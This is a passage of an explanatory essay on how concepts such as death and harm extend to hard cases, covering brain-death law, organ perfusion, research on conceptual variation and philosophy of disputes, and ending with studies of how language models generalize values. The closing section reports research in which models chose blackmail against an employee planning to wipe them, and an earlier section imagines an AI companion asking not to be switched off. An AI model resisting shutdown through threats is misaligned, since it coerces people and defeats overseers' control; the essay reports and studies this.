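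A third position is that the law has to choose where to draw the line. Clinton describes dying as a gradual process that societies reduce to a single moment because they need one. Roelofs separated the question of whether brain death is a kind of death, as a square is a kind of rectangle, from whether to *treat* it as death. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* reports that some legal scholars call brain death a legal fiction, meaning something the law treats as true for a practical purpose, much as it treats a company as a person. This position accurately describes what the Harvard committee did. But it doesn't explain why the line should be drawn at brain death, and it leaves no answer for parents who hear "your daughter is dead" as a statement of fact.

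### The revision that stalled

Another problem with the act is that it requires *all* functions of the brain to stop, but doctors do not test for all of them. *A survey of American neurologists about brain death* reports that electrical activity persists in 20% of correctly diagnosed patients. In more than half, the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, still controls the release of hormones that, among other things, regulate how much water the kidneys retain.

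Some defenders say these functions don't matter because machines or drugs can replace them. But a ventilator also replaces breathing, which doctors do test. If replaceable functions don't count, consciousness may be the only one that does, and the defender ends up with Veatch's view. Others point to the act's final sentence, which requires doctors to follow "accepted medical standards". *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies* objects that this confuses the tests for death with the condition they are supposed to detect. The objection seems right, since doctors can choose how to test for the loss of all functions, but that doesn't let them ignore some of those functions.

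In 2020 the Uniform Law Commission set out to revise the act it had written. One draft replaced "all functions of the entire brain" with permanent coma, permanent loss of spontaneous breathing and loss of brainstem reflexes, which would have matched the law to the tests. The National Catholic Bioethics Center and the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (2023) objected that the change would replace whole brain death with partial brain death. The American College of Physicians, in *New ACP paper addresses ethical issues in determining death* (2023), wanted the act clarified but otherwise kept. Some doctors proposed no longer equating brain death with death.

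The commission indefinitely paused its work on rewriting the rule in 2023. *The Enigma of Brain Death* attributes this to the discovery that bodies can survive for years after a diagnosis of brain death, which left the commissioners with no shared reason for the rule. The 1980 compromise had worked only while people could agree on the criteria for death without agreeing on what death is.

Families have taken the dispute to court. In 2026, parents in Houston sued to stop a hospital from testing their two-year-old daughter for brain death after she nearly drowned. *Texas family fights for the right to deny brain death testing* (Ma, 2026) explains that a Texas hospital may withdraw life support once doctors declare a patient brain dead, so the test could take the decision away from the parents. A judge granted them a temporary injunction. *A 2-year-old at the center of a Texas brain-death dispute*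 (ABC News, 2026) reports that the hospital approached 36 others about a transfer, but 35 refused and one wanted her tested first. The family eventually moved her to Louisiana, where she died in August after doctors removed her breathing tubes.

### Restarting the blood after death

Organ donation has raised problems for the heart-and-lung criterion too. Many donors die after their families agree to end life support. The heart stops, doctors wait a few minutes and declare death, and surgeons then remove the organs. In a newer procedure, normothermic regional perfusion (NRP), surgeons first connect the body to a pump that sends blood through the organs again, which keeps them in better condition. In one version, the heart starts beating again inside the donor's chest. More than 109,000 Americans are waiting for a transplant, and about twelve die each day for lack of one.

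Under the dead donor rule, as described in *The Evolving Role of Extracorporeal In Situ Perfusion Technology*, donors must be dead before surgeons take their organs, and taking the organs must not be what kills them. Critics say normothermic regional perfusion (NRP) breaks this rule by reversing the condition that made the donor dead. In NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026), the bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross argues that declaring someone dead because circulation has stopped means nobody will try to restart it, yet NRP does.

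The dispute depends partly on the word "irreversible". A few minutes after a heart stops, doctors might still be able to restart it, so its stopping is permanent only in the sense that it will not restart by itself and nobody will try to restart it. That sense of "permanent" was enough as long as nobody tried. Turan (2025), in *Thoracoabdominal normothermic regional perfusion*, examines these distinctions and concludes that NRP is not only permissible but morally required where it is affordable and feasible.

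A defender can also say that the donor stays dead because surgeons clamp the vessels that supply the head, so no blood reaches the brain. This defence fits Bernat's theory that all death is brain death much better than it fits the act, under which stopped circulation alone is enough. But if the brain could still have recovered when the pump started, the clamps helped to make the declaration of death true. Defenders will reply that the clamps only prevent a rescue that the family had already declined.

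The clamps can fail. In November 2025 the US transplant network (OPTN) said in *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* that it had verified reports of blood returning to donors' brains, though it called such events extremely rare. In May 2026 the network's president told surgeons, in HRSA's *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion*, not to give donors paralysing drugs because they could hide an attempt to breathe. On November 6 the network approved its first national policy on NRP, effective December 6, 2026. The policy requires surgeons to cut the vessels as well as clamp them, so that any blood that gets past a clamp drains away. Critics told NPR that most surgeons already did this and that the policy leaves the main question open.

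Countries have responded differently. In 2020, Britain halted the version that restarts circulation in the chest, according to *Heart Transplantation and Donation After Circulatory Death in Children*, but it still allows the version limited to the abdomen. Spain and the United States use both versions.

### Three ways to judge one patient

Suppose a woman meets every criterion for brain death but is still on a ventilator. If we go by likeness to familiar cases, she is alive, because she resembles a sleeping patient far more than a corpse. She is warm, her heart beats, her chest rises and falls, and a cut on her hand would heal.

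Comparing causes gives a less clear answer. In an ordinary death, the failing heart destroys the brain, which permanently ends consciousness, and it also starts the breakdown of the rest of the body. In this woman, consciousness has ended but the breakdown has not begun. She counts as dead if the analogy preserves the link to consciousness, but alive if it preserves the link to the body's breakdown. As with the two bombs in the restaurant, the structure of the cases does not determine which relation matters.

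The remaining guide is the reason the concept matters, which seemed to work best for the memorial truck in the park. For death, it leads to several answers, because people use "dead" to decide several things.

| What a death allows | What matters for that decision | Does it apply to the woman on the ventilator? |
|---|---|---|
| Ending treatment | Whether treatment can still benefit her | Yes, if she can never be conscious again |
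| Removing vital organs | Whether this would harm or wrong her, and whether she agreed | Disputed |
| Burial or cremation | Whether her body has stopped working | No |
| Inheritance | Whether there is a definite date after which her property passes on | Yes, if the law fixes a date |

Even among people who are sure she is dead, hardly anyone would bury her while her heart was beating. Many people who think she is alive would still see no point in treating her. Before ventilators, one event settled all these questions at about the same time, so nobody needed to ask which one people were answering when they called someone dead.

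### Splitting the concept by its jobs

When the uses of a concept no longer coincide, a society can make a separate rule for each. American law has already done this for stopping treatment. In 1976 the Quinlan case established that a surrogate, such as a parent, can decide to end life support for a patient who is still alive. Doctors therefore don't need to declare a patient dead before turning off a ventilator, so one of the Harvard committee's two reasons for redefining death mostly no longer applies.

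Organ removal would be much harder to separate from death. A rule could allow it when a patient has permanently lost consciousness and had agreed to donate, whether or not the patient counts as dead. Surgeons would no longer need a theory of the organism, and nobody would have to pretend that a heart beating in a donor's chest had stopped irreversibly. But someone who believes the woman on the ventilator is alive will say that the surgeons kill her. A new rule would not resolve that objection. It would only make explicit the moral question of whether surgeons may end the life of a person who will never be conscious again and agreed to it.

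Some people propose going further and letting patients who choose euthanasia die by having their vital organs removed (Stein, 2026, *A new proposal for organ donation sparks concern*). These patients could be conscious until the anaesthetic, so the proposal rests on their consent rather than on any view about when death occurs. The dead donor rule currently prevents this, which shows why many people want to keep the rule even if the definition of death behind it is imperfect.

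Splitting the concept of death also creates practical problems. David Magnus, a bioethicist at Stanford, told Ma that medicine needs a "clear line" between life and death, or intensive care units will lose room for patients who could recover. Separate rules for treatment and organ removal could each be clear, but families would have to understand several decisions at a terrible time. The Kansas law also showed that people become suspicious when the standard for donors seems to differ from the standard for everyone else.

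Each new rule also needs safeguards that the single concept of death used to provide, as well as some that it never provided. Bruce Tucker's surgeons could win their case by showing that he was already dead. A rule written specifically for organ removal would also have to state who must agree to the removal.

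## When people disagree about a hard case, is there a fact they disagree about?

Two doctors can agree on every test result from a brain-dead patient and still disagree about whether she is dead. One of them may be wrong, they may mean different things by "dead", or there may be nothing about the word that determines whether it applies to her. The difference matters because more evidence can correct a mistake but can't settle what a word means.

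### How much do concepts vary from person to person?

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how far people who use the same word differ in their concepts. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and asked half about animals and half about politicians. Each person was given one target, such as a finch, and chose which member of each of 36 pairs was more similar to it, such as a whale or a penguin. Every question came up twice, and participants guessed how many people in 100 would agree with each answer.

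People repeated their own answers 88% of the time, so they were not guessing. Agreement between different people averaged 50%. Marti and colleagues take this to mean that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as to agree, which can't be quite right. If a share *p* of people choose the first of two answers, two people picked at random agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never below one-half. The lowest average for a single word was 33%, so these averages must measure something stricter than plain agreement, and the 50% can't be compared directly with the 88%.

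Better evidence comes from sorting people into groups with similar answers, but it is hard to tell a real difference between two people from each person's own inconsistency. Marti and colleagues used a method called the Chinese restaurant process, in which people enter a restaurant one by one and choose tables, which represent the groups. When *n* people are already seated, the next person starts a new table with probability 1/(*n* + 1), and otherwise tends to join a crowded one. This favours a small number of groups. The method then balances that preference against how well each grouping explains the answers. Two people at the same table are expected to agree 88% of the time, as often as participants agreed with themselves.

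With only two people, the formulas start from even odds that they share a table. Each matching answer multiplies those odds by about 1.76, and each mismatch divides them by about 4.1. The two people therefore probably share a table if they agree on at least 26 of the 36 questions, and probably don't otherwise.

In samples of up to 100 people per word, the method found 5 to 13 groups for animals and 9 to 19 for politicians. Samples miss rare groups, so Marti and colleagues borrowed a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet caught. In its simpler form, it is

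estimated total = groups found + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

where *n* is the number of people, f₁ is the number of groups with one member, and f₂ is the number with two. If 100 people formed ten groups, four with one member and two with two, the estimate would be about 14. From a refined version of this formula, Marti and colleagues conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants in the population.

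Participants were largely unaware of this. On most questions, they guessed that about two-thirds of people would agree with them, even when almost nobody did.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, and the method found similar numbers of groups. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people split over whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that some of these people may have differed in their concept of "graceful" rather than their concept of seals.

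Neither experiment tested a moral concept or measured where a concept stops applying. Two people could disagree over whether a finch is more like a chicken or an eagle and still agree on which animals are birds. So we can't conclude that there are ten to thirty concepts of harm, or that people who differ in this way would reach different verdicts. But the results make it risky to assume that everyone who uses a word has the same concept, or would notice if they didn't.

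Differences between people's concepts may cause little trouble in ordinary conversation. *Avoiding Conflict* (Kabbach and Herbelot, 2021) compared computer models of word meaning built from different collections of text, and concluded that people may be able to communicate without sharing the same concepts, as long as they avoid conflict. Two people's concepts of harm might never conflict when they talk about theft and broken bones, but might conflict when they discuss a case unlike either.

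### Four ways to disagree about harm

Suppose Ana secretly reads her neighbour's diary and tells nobody, and the neighbour never finds out. Ben says Ana harmed the neighbour, and Cara says she didn't. Their disagreement could have any of four sources, and each needs a different test.

| Source | How it might arise here | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Different beliefs about the facts | Ben suspects that Ana let a secret slip, and Cara does not | Give both the same information |
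| Different concepts behind one word | By "harm", Ben means any setback to someone's interests, and Cara means suffering | Have them describe the case without the word |
| Different weights on shared criteria | Both count suffering and loss of privacy, but Ben gives privacy more weight | Change one feature at a time and note when each verdict changes |
| A concept that gives no answer | Neither the meaning of "harm" nor the facts settle the case | See whether informed people could reasonably extend the word either way |

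A real disagreement can have several of these sources at once. The people who split almost evenly over whether a guide dog breaks a no-dogs rule had all read the same story, so different beliefs about the facts are a less likely source. But the split doesn't show which of the other three were involved.

### Taking the word away

The test for different concepts comes from *Verbal Disputes*, by the philosopher David Chalmers. The paper begins with William James's story of a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing its front, side and back, since the squirrel faces him throughout. Once people see the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

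Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some word means. To test for this, the two sides stop using the word and look for a remaining disagreement that is part of the original dispute. If they were arguing over whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer, they can still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife. But people arguing over whether Pluto is a planet may find that they disagree only about how to use "planet".

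If each side can offer a definition, they can replace the disputed word with two new ones. Karen, in the first section, made a dishonest statement that happened to be true. Let "lie₁" mean a dishonest statement that is also false, and "lie₂" any dishonest statement. Everyone can agree that Karen told a lie₂ but not a lie₁. If they also agree on how much to blame her, their dispute was only about the word "lie". If one side blames her less because her statement was true, they disagree about blame and can argue about that directly.

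Ben and Cara can do the same. If they agree that the neighbour lost some privacy and did not suffer, and that Ana should apologise, they disagree only about the word "harm". But if Ben thinks that Ana owes the neighbour compensation and Cara doesn't, new definitions won't end the dispute.

A verbal dispute can still matter. Chalmers points out that classifying an act as "torture" or "murder" can seriously affect someone's life. If a law compensates everyone who suffers "harm", Ben and Cara's dispute could decide whether the neighbour gets any money. They could then ask what the law's wording means, or whether legislators should change it.

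The test also has an exception. If a language had only one moral word, "good", banning it would leave people unable to express their moral disagreements, but those disagreements would still be real. English has many moral words, so Ben and Cara can move from "harm" to "wrong" and from "wrong" to "ought". If they still disagree about what Ana ought to do, they may have no simpler words to explain why. Vermeulen (2018) argues in *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness* that accounts based on the meaning of the disputed sentence, including Chalmers's, don't cover every merely verbal dispute, so finding no difference in meaning may not be enough to show that a dispute is substantive.

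### Does a new case already have an answer?

People who share a concept and agree on the facts may still face a case that the concept does not settle. Waismann called this open texture. In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) say a word has open texture if there could be something for which neither the word's established use nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether the word applies.

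Shapiro and Roberts quote Simon Blackburn's example of the word "mother". One woman can now provide the egg, another carry the pregnancy and a third raise the child. Blackburn thinks it is fruitless to ask which is the "real" mother, because the word is not adapted to these circumstances. According to Shapiro and Roberts, speakers can decide the matter one way or the other, let the word mean different things in different contexts, or coin terms such as "gestational mother". In each case, speakers decide how to use the word rather than discover what it already meant.

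If "harm" has open texture in the diary case, Ben and Cara's disagreement over whether it applies isn't about an existing fact. They can still have good reasons for extending the word one way. For example, Ben might argue that people need protection from secret intrusions because they can't complain about them.

It can be hard to tell a case that has no answer from one whose answer nobody knows. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not distinguishing satisfactorily between semantic points (what words mean) and epistemic points (what people can know). Once we know what each of the three women did, no hidden fact about motherhood seems to remain. The distinction matters for harm because, if we can't tell whether an animal feels pain, there may well be a fact we are missing.

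In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described another kind of disagreement, over what he called "essentially contested concepts". His examples included art, democracy and social justice. Such a concept expresses approval of something with several valuable parts, and people can reasonably rank the parts differently. Gallie imagined a sport in which the champions are the team that plays best, whatever the score. Fans who value speed and fans who value tactics will name different champions, and neither group will think they disagree only about a definition.

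Gallie's account fits disagreements about how to weigh considerations better than Waismann's does. People who argue about whether a tax is fair usually know that fairness includes both need and merit, and they aren't facing a kind of case they hadn't foreseen. Gallie's account fits "harm" less well, because people use "harm" to condemn, not to praise, and most applications of it are uncontroversial.

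Gallie also has to explain why rival users share one concept. Part of his answer is that they all claim to follow the same original example. But a shared origin isn't enough. Physicists and neuroscientists both inherited the idea of temperature, and they no longer compete over what it is. The fans in Gallie's example do compete, perhaps because only one team can hold the title. Similarly, people with different ideas of fairness may have to live under one tax law.

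### Could people discover what harm really is?

People used the word "gold" long before they knew about atomic numbers, and a jeweller could be wrong about a nugget even if everyone in town agreed with him. The philosopher Richard Boyd argues that moral words can work similarly. On his theory, a word refers to the property that regulates its use in a way that tends to make people's beliefs about that property more accurate over time. He suggests that "good" refers to a cluster of mutually supporting things that meet human needs, such as friendship, health and control over one's own life. If "harm" works like this too, a new case can have a right answer before anyone knows it, and a whole society can get it wrong.

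Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons challenge this theory with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. In the version in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* (2018), the word "good" is regulated on Earth by whether an act maximises happiness, and on Twin Earth by whether people could will the act as a universal law. Suppose an Earthling calls it good to kill one innocent person to save five, and a Twin Earthling denies this. If "good" refers to a different property on each planet, both could be right, just as an American and a Briton could both be right when they give different rules for "football". But the two seem to disagree, so Horgan and Timmons conclude that Boyd's theory gives the wrong account of what moral words mean.

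*A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* replies that the objection never applied to Boyd's theory, because the theory also places an epistemic constraint, one concerning knowledge, on what a word can refer to. In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow defend a different theory, analytic naturalism, and argue that disagreement between communities creates no special difficulty for it. Jorn Sonderholm questioned whether our intuitions about such a strange case are reliable, and Horgan and Timmons answer him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

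The two communities do seem to disagree, but that doesn't prove that they disagree about a shared property. Suppose they had to run a hospital together. They could adopt separate words, "good₁" and "good₂", and agree on which acts each word covers. They would still disagree about whether to kill one patient to save five. They could disagree about what to do even if there were no moral fact for either side to get wrong. A realist would say there is also a fact about what they ought to do, and the thought experiment can't rule that out.

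### What if the cases had come in a different order?

The philosopher Mark Wilson noticed that the order in which people meet new cases can shape a concept's extension. Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, adapts one of Wilson's examples. The Druids live on an isolated island where birds are the only things that fly, and their word for a bird is "ave". They believe that all aves are alive and that only aves can fly.

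A Druid named Edwin sees an aeroplane. If he first sees it in the sky, he calls it an ave, and when it lands he concludes that some aves are not alive. If he first sees it on the ground, he says it is not an ave, and when it takes off he concludes that some things other than aves can fly. Either way, Edwin thinks he is using the word as he always has.

Something similar happened with zebras. Naturalists introduced the name "Grant's zebra" around 1820 for a kind of zebra in Kenya, and a few years later "Chapman's zebra" for a kind in what is now Zimbabwe. They later found that the two interbreed near the Zambezi river and gradually merge into each other. Jackman thinks that if they had explored that region before reaching Zimbabwe, "Grant's zebra" would probably have come to mean the whole species.

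The order of cases also mattered in the exemplar model, where it changed which category contained a new item's nearest neighbours. For Edwin, the order determines which of two old beliefs he keeps when they conflict. The same might happen with a value. People who believe both that harm always hurts and that losing something important is always a harm might give up either belief, depending on which kind of counterexample they meet first.

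Jackman argues that the later use of a word helps to determine its earlier meaning. On this view, if Edwin ends up using "ave" for flying things, that is what he meant by it even before the aeroplane came. This doesn't require the future to cause anything in the past, just as a lottery ticket can be the winning ticket on the day someone buys it, even though the draw is five days later. For Jackman, later use settles earlier meaning only if it preserves enough of the established beliefs and no rival use preserves significantly more.

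Wilson did not draw this conclusion. He thought we should judge a word's extension by what we can reasonably extrapolate from people's practice at the time. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* objects that Edwin's supposedly unchanged understanding would have to include something about events that have not happened yet.

Another possibility, based on work by Hartry Field, is that "ave" used to refer partly to birds and partly to flying things. On this view, "Some aves are tasty" was true because it is true on either reading. "All aves lay eggs" was neither true nor false, because it is true of birds but not of everything that flies. This seems a better model for values than Jackman's. If later use settled what "harm" had always meant, one side in an old dispute could turn out to have been right only because of which cases people happened to meet next.

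Wilson's examples also expose a weakness in the fourth test for Ben and Cara. Jackman observes that a word with an unsettled extension rarely seems unsettled to the person using it. Edwin would reject the other use of "ave" in both stories, so asking whether he could accept it would reveal little. A better test would be to show the same cases to different people in different orders. If the order changes their verdicts, and they understand all the cases by the end, their earlier use of the word probably did not settle whether it applied.

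Wilson later developed a broader view of concepts. He thinks analytic philosophers have been too optimistic about people's ability to form concepts with sharp boundaries (Milkov 2010, *Mark Wilson, Wandering Significance*).

### Can a digital mind be harmed?

Suppose a company uses an AI agent on a project for a year, then deletes it while it is still working towards its goal. Ben says the company harmed the agent, and Cara says it did not.

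People who disagree about a hard case may disagree about whether the agent could feel anything. That seems to be a disagreement about a fact, though the fact is hard to investigate and it may sometimes be unclear what counts as feeling. Kneer's participants judged a robot's lies much as they judged a human's, but we can't tell from this whether they thought a robot could suffer, because someone can blame a machine for what it does without believing that anything can be bad for it.

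Suppose Ben and Cara agree that the agent felt nothing. Ben may still say that deletion harmed it by ending its pursuit of a goal, while Cara says that harm requires suffering. They can test these definitions on familiar cases. Cara's definition implies that painlessly killing a sleeping person does not harm that person, which few people would accept. Ben's might imply that switching off a thermostat harms it, unless he can explain why a thermostat has no interests. Each may therefore revise their definition before returning to the agent.

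Copies raise a different problem. Suppose the agent does have feelings, and the company runs two identical copies of it for an hour, then painlessly deletes one. Is the deletion like killing a person, or like making someone forget the last hour? People learned the concept of harm from creatures with one body and one life, just as they learned "mother" when one woman usually filled every role. Ben and Cara might know everything about what the copies felt and still not know whether "harm" applies to the deletion.

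For Waismann, this could be a case that people have to decide. Gallie would expect a long argument in which each side claims to be faithful to the same clear examples, such as an injured child or a beaten dog. A realist like Boyd would look for the property those examples share and ask whether the deleted copy's loss has it too. But if that property is a cluster of features, some can be present without the others. An agent might have friendships and some control over its own activities but nothing that corresponds to health. Even a realist might then have to accept that some cases have no answer.

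Wilson's examples suggest that whether the public considers deleting a digital mind harmful may depend on which digital minds people meet first. If they first know an AI as a companion that asks them not to switch it off, they may count deletion as harm and later extend that view to copies. But they may decide deletion is harmless if they first know AI as a program that engineers copy and delete a thousand times a day, and later apply that view to the companion. Which kind they met first would not be a good reason for either verdict.

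The question of what an agent feels seems the most important of these, and it is also the most likely to have an answer that research could find. People are more likely to have to settle the question about copies by deciding what protection a copy should have.

### What should a machine learn from split verdicts?

Suppose developers ask 100 people whether deleting the agent harmed it, and 40 say yes. A machine that learns only the average can't distinguish between two situations. Everyone might be unsure, with a 40% chance of saying yes each time, or 40 people might firmly believe that the deletion was harmful and 60 that it wasn't. If the developers ask everyone again, people in the first situation will repeat their answers about 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²), while people in the second will always repeat them.

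Taking the majority answer works well when people make independent mistakes about a question that has an answer. If eleven people each have a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. But if people disagree because they are using two different concepts, the majority answer only shows which concept is more common among the people asked. The machine needs a record of who gave which answers so that it can group people, as Marti and colleagues did, and learn how each group extends the word.

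Majority verdicts can also be inconsistent with each other. Suppose three people agree that deletion harmed the agent only if both the agent had feelings and deletion set back its interests.

| | Did it have feelings? | Did deletion set back its interests? | Was it harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cara | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

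Each person's views are consistent, but a machine that learned the three majority answers would classify the agent as meeting both conditions for harm and yet not harmed. None of the three people holds that combination of views.

How the machine should treat a split in people's verdicts also depends on whether the case already has an answer. If Boyd is right, the verdicts are evidence about a property, so the machine should give more weight to well-informed people and look for errors that many people share. If the case falls in an area of open texture, there is no answer yet to be uncertain about, so the 40% is not the probability that the agent was harmed. The machine should then record the case as unsettled and update its concept if people later decide it.

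For an essentially contested concept, the machine should keep the rival rankings separate, along with the reasons for each, because a compromise between them may be one that nobody would defend. Moral Twin Earth is a reason not to treat the groups' concepts as unrelated. A machine that gave each group its own definition of "harm" could describe both views accurately and still leave out the fact that the groups want incompatible things done.

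Because of Wilson's order effect, developers should show the cases to different people in different orders and check whether the verdicts change. Otherwise, even a unanimous verdict may depend on which case everyone saw first.

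## How do current language models extend values to new cases?

A language model such as Claude or GPT learns from vast amounts of text, including much that people have written about right and wrong. Extending a value to a new case can draw on three separate abilities. For example, a model might notice that deleting one of two identical digital minds is like making someone forget an hour, judge the deletion as most people would, and act on that judgment if it were put in charge of those minds. Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at another, so each needs its own evidence.

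### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu started the debate about analogy with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They gave letter puzzles to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and to 57 students. In one simple puzzle, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the solver must change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m". GPT-3 scored above the students' average on most types of puzzle.

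A language model might solve letter puzzles only by remembering similar ones from the internet. To test this, Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, moved some letters of the alphabet or replaced them with symbols, and showed solvers the new order. If "b" and "u" trade places, "a u c d" changes to "a u c e". People still did well on simple puzzles, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse than with the ordinary alphabet. Donvito and Lieto give averages of 75% for people and between 35% and 49% for the three models. The models could usually name the next letter in a new alphabet, so misunderstanding the instructions doesn't explain the drop.

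Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that they had designed many of their original puzzles from scratch, so GPT-3 was unlikely to have seen anything like them. According to *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026), Webb and colleagues later reported that models did better on scrambled alphabets when able to run code to help with counting.

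Long and colleagues gave five newer models 1,200 puzzles each in a scrambled alphabet. Half used neighbouring letters, and half used every second letter.

| Model | Neighbouring letters | Every second letter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

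In earlier research, people averaged 51.5% on the harder kind of puzzle. The best models can therefore now handle an unfamiliar alphabet, though others still have odd gaps. For example, Qwen3.8-27B solved only 3% of the puzzles that used every second letter and required correcting one wrong letter in a sequence. The experiment also used only one scrambled alphabet.

Unlike the Structure-Mapping Engine, these models don't need someone to list the relations in each case before they can compare them. GPT-5.4 found the relations in the raw letters, but each puzzle had one simple rule. In the two restaurant bomb cases, many relations match, and the difficulty is knowing which of them matters morally.

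### Right answers from the wrong rule

A model can also solve a puzzle without finding the rule its designer intended. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using 480 puzzles from the ConceptARC collection. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must make the same change to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 solved 77% of the puzzles when given the grids as text, compared with 73% for people who saw them as pictures.

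The researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer. In one puzzle, where the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed removing the two smallest shapes and breaking ties by the numbers that stood for their colours. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. In another puzzle, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the right colour by counting how often each colour appeared, although the intended rule was to pick the colour in the middle. Overall, the best models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did.

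The comparison between models and people is not quite even, because only the models received colours as numbers and could treat the order of those numbers as a clue. The researchers also had people's rules only for puzzles that those people had solved. But the models' errors resemble those of the classifier that learned to recognise snow instead of wolves. A score alone can understate a model's grasp of a concept as well as overstate it. When o3 was given the grids as pictures and couldn't run code, its accuracy fell to about 6%, yet a substantial share of the models' rules for pictures captured the right idea.

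In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built 1,600 new coloured-grid puzzles, each with ten test grids. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids, but each model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. The models' internal representations grouped puzzles mainly by operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, and less by concepts such as "inside and outside". If something similar happens with values, a model might group cases by what someone does, such as deleting or copying, instead of by why it matters, though we can't infer this from coloured grids alone.

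Stories are closer to moral cases than grids are. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) describes a 2024 benchmark in which language models did well when two stories were alike in both surface and structure, but struggled when the analogy was not apparent on the surface. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) found that when models compared stories successfully, their internal representations of the two stories aligned more closely, even though the stories had few words in common. So models can sometimes match stories by structure, but like people, they find it easier when the stories are also alike on the surface.

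### What is right, what people do and what a model would do

Suppose someone sees a burglar breaking into a house and realises that it is their best friend. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) put cases like this to six models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek-V3.1. The crime was assault, fraud or burglary, with four levels of severity, and the criminal was a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative of the witness. For each case, the researchers asked three questions:

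- Is it right to report it?
- Do people report it?
- Do you report it?

On average, the models chose reporting the crime as the right action more than 90% of the time, and answered that they would report it themselves about as often. But they predicted that people would report it only about half the time, and less often the closer the relationship. For the burglary by a best friend, o3-mini answered that reporting was right because justice outweighs personal ties, but that people do not report it because they feel torn by loyalty.

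The models therefore had some information about how loyalty affects people, but it had little influence on their own answers. The study describes this as a gap that could make a model's advice seem detached from how people live. But answers like these could equally be what many users want. Someone who asks whether to report a violent brother may already know that most people would stay silent, and may want advice on what is right.

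The third question is also ambiguous. Each case described the criminal by their relationship to the witness (e.g. "their sibling"), but the question was about what "you" would do. A model that ignored the relationship may have given loyalty too little weight, or it may have treated the criminal as someone else's sibling. An answer of "yes" is also only a statement about what the model would do, because none of the models could actually call the police.

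Four annotators judged 80 of the cases to check the predictions. All four agreed on 61% of them, and the models' predictions tracked their answers well. But the annotators judged whether each crime *should* be reported, so their answers are a poor test of whether models can predict what people *do*. The study acknowledges that it can't establish how well the predictions match real behaviour.

Moral judgments can differ between communities as well as between individuals. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) put moral questions to 13 open-weight models in six languages. One set of questions came with verdicts from speakers of each language, and the researchers used an F1 score, where 1 is perfect, to measure how well the models matched the majority verdict. The models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32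 in Hindi.

The models' reasoning changed much less across languages than their verdicts did, though it should have changed too if the models had learned each community's morality. In a close analysis of one model's explanations, reasoning from consequences dominated in every language except Hindi, where appeals to duty were most common. The low scores may partly reflect a failure to do the task at all, because random guessing between two answers would usually score about 0.5, well above the Hindi result. In any case, the language of a question is not a good reason for the verdict to change.

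Neither study shows whether models recognise cases that divide people. Farid and colleagues scored answers against the majority, so a case that split people 51 to 49 counted the same as one on which everyone agreed. A model could therefore match every majority verdict without being able to distinguish hard cases from easy ones.

### Acting on a value in an unfamiliar setting

In 2025 Anthropic found that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 family, sometimes chose blackmail in fictional dilemmas like the following. An AI agent with access to a company's email reads that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe the agent, and also that Kyle is having an affair. The agent can accept the decision or threaten to expose him.

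Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause and compared ways to fix it in *Teaching Claude Why*. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools, such as the ability to send email. They concluded that in situations this training didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, which included science fiction about dangerous AI. In one dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Its good conduct seemed to depend partly on the model playing the character of Claude.

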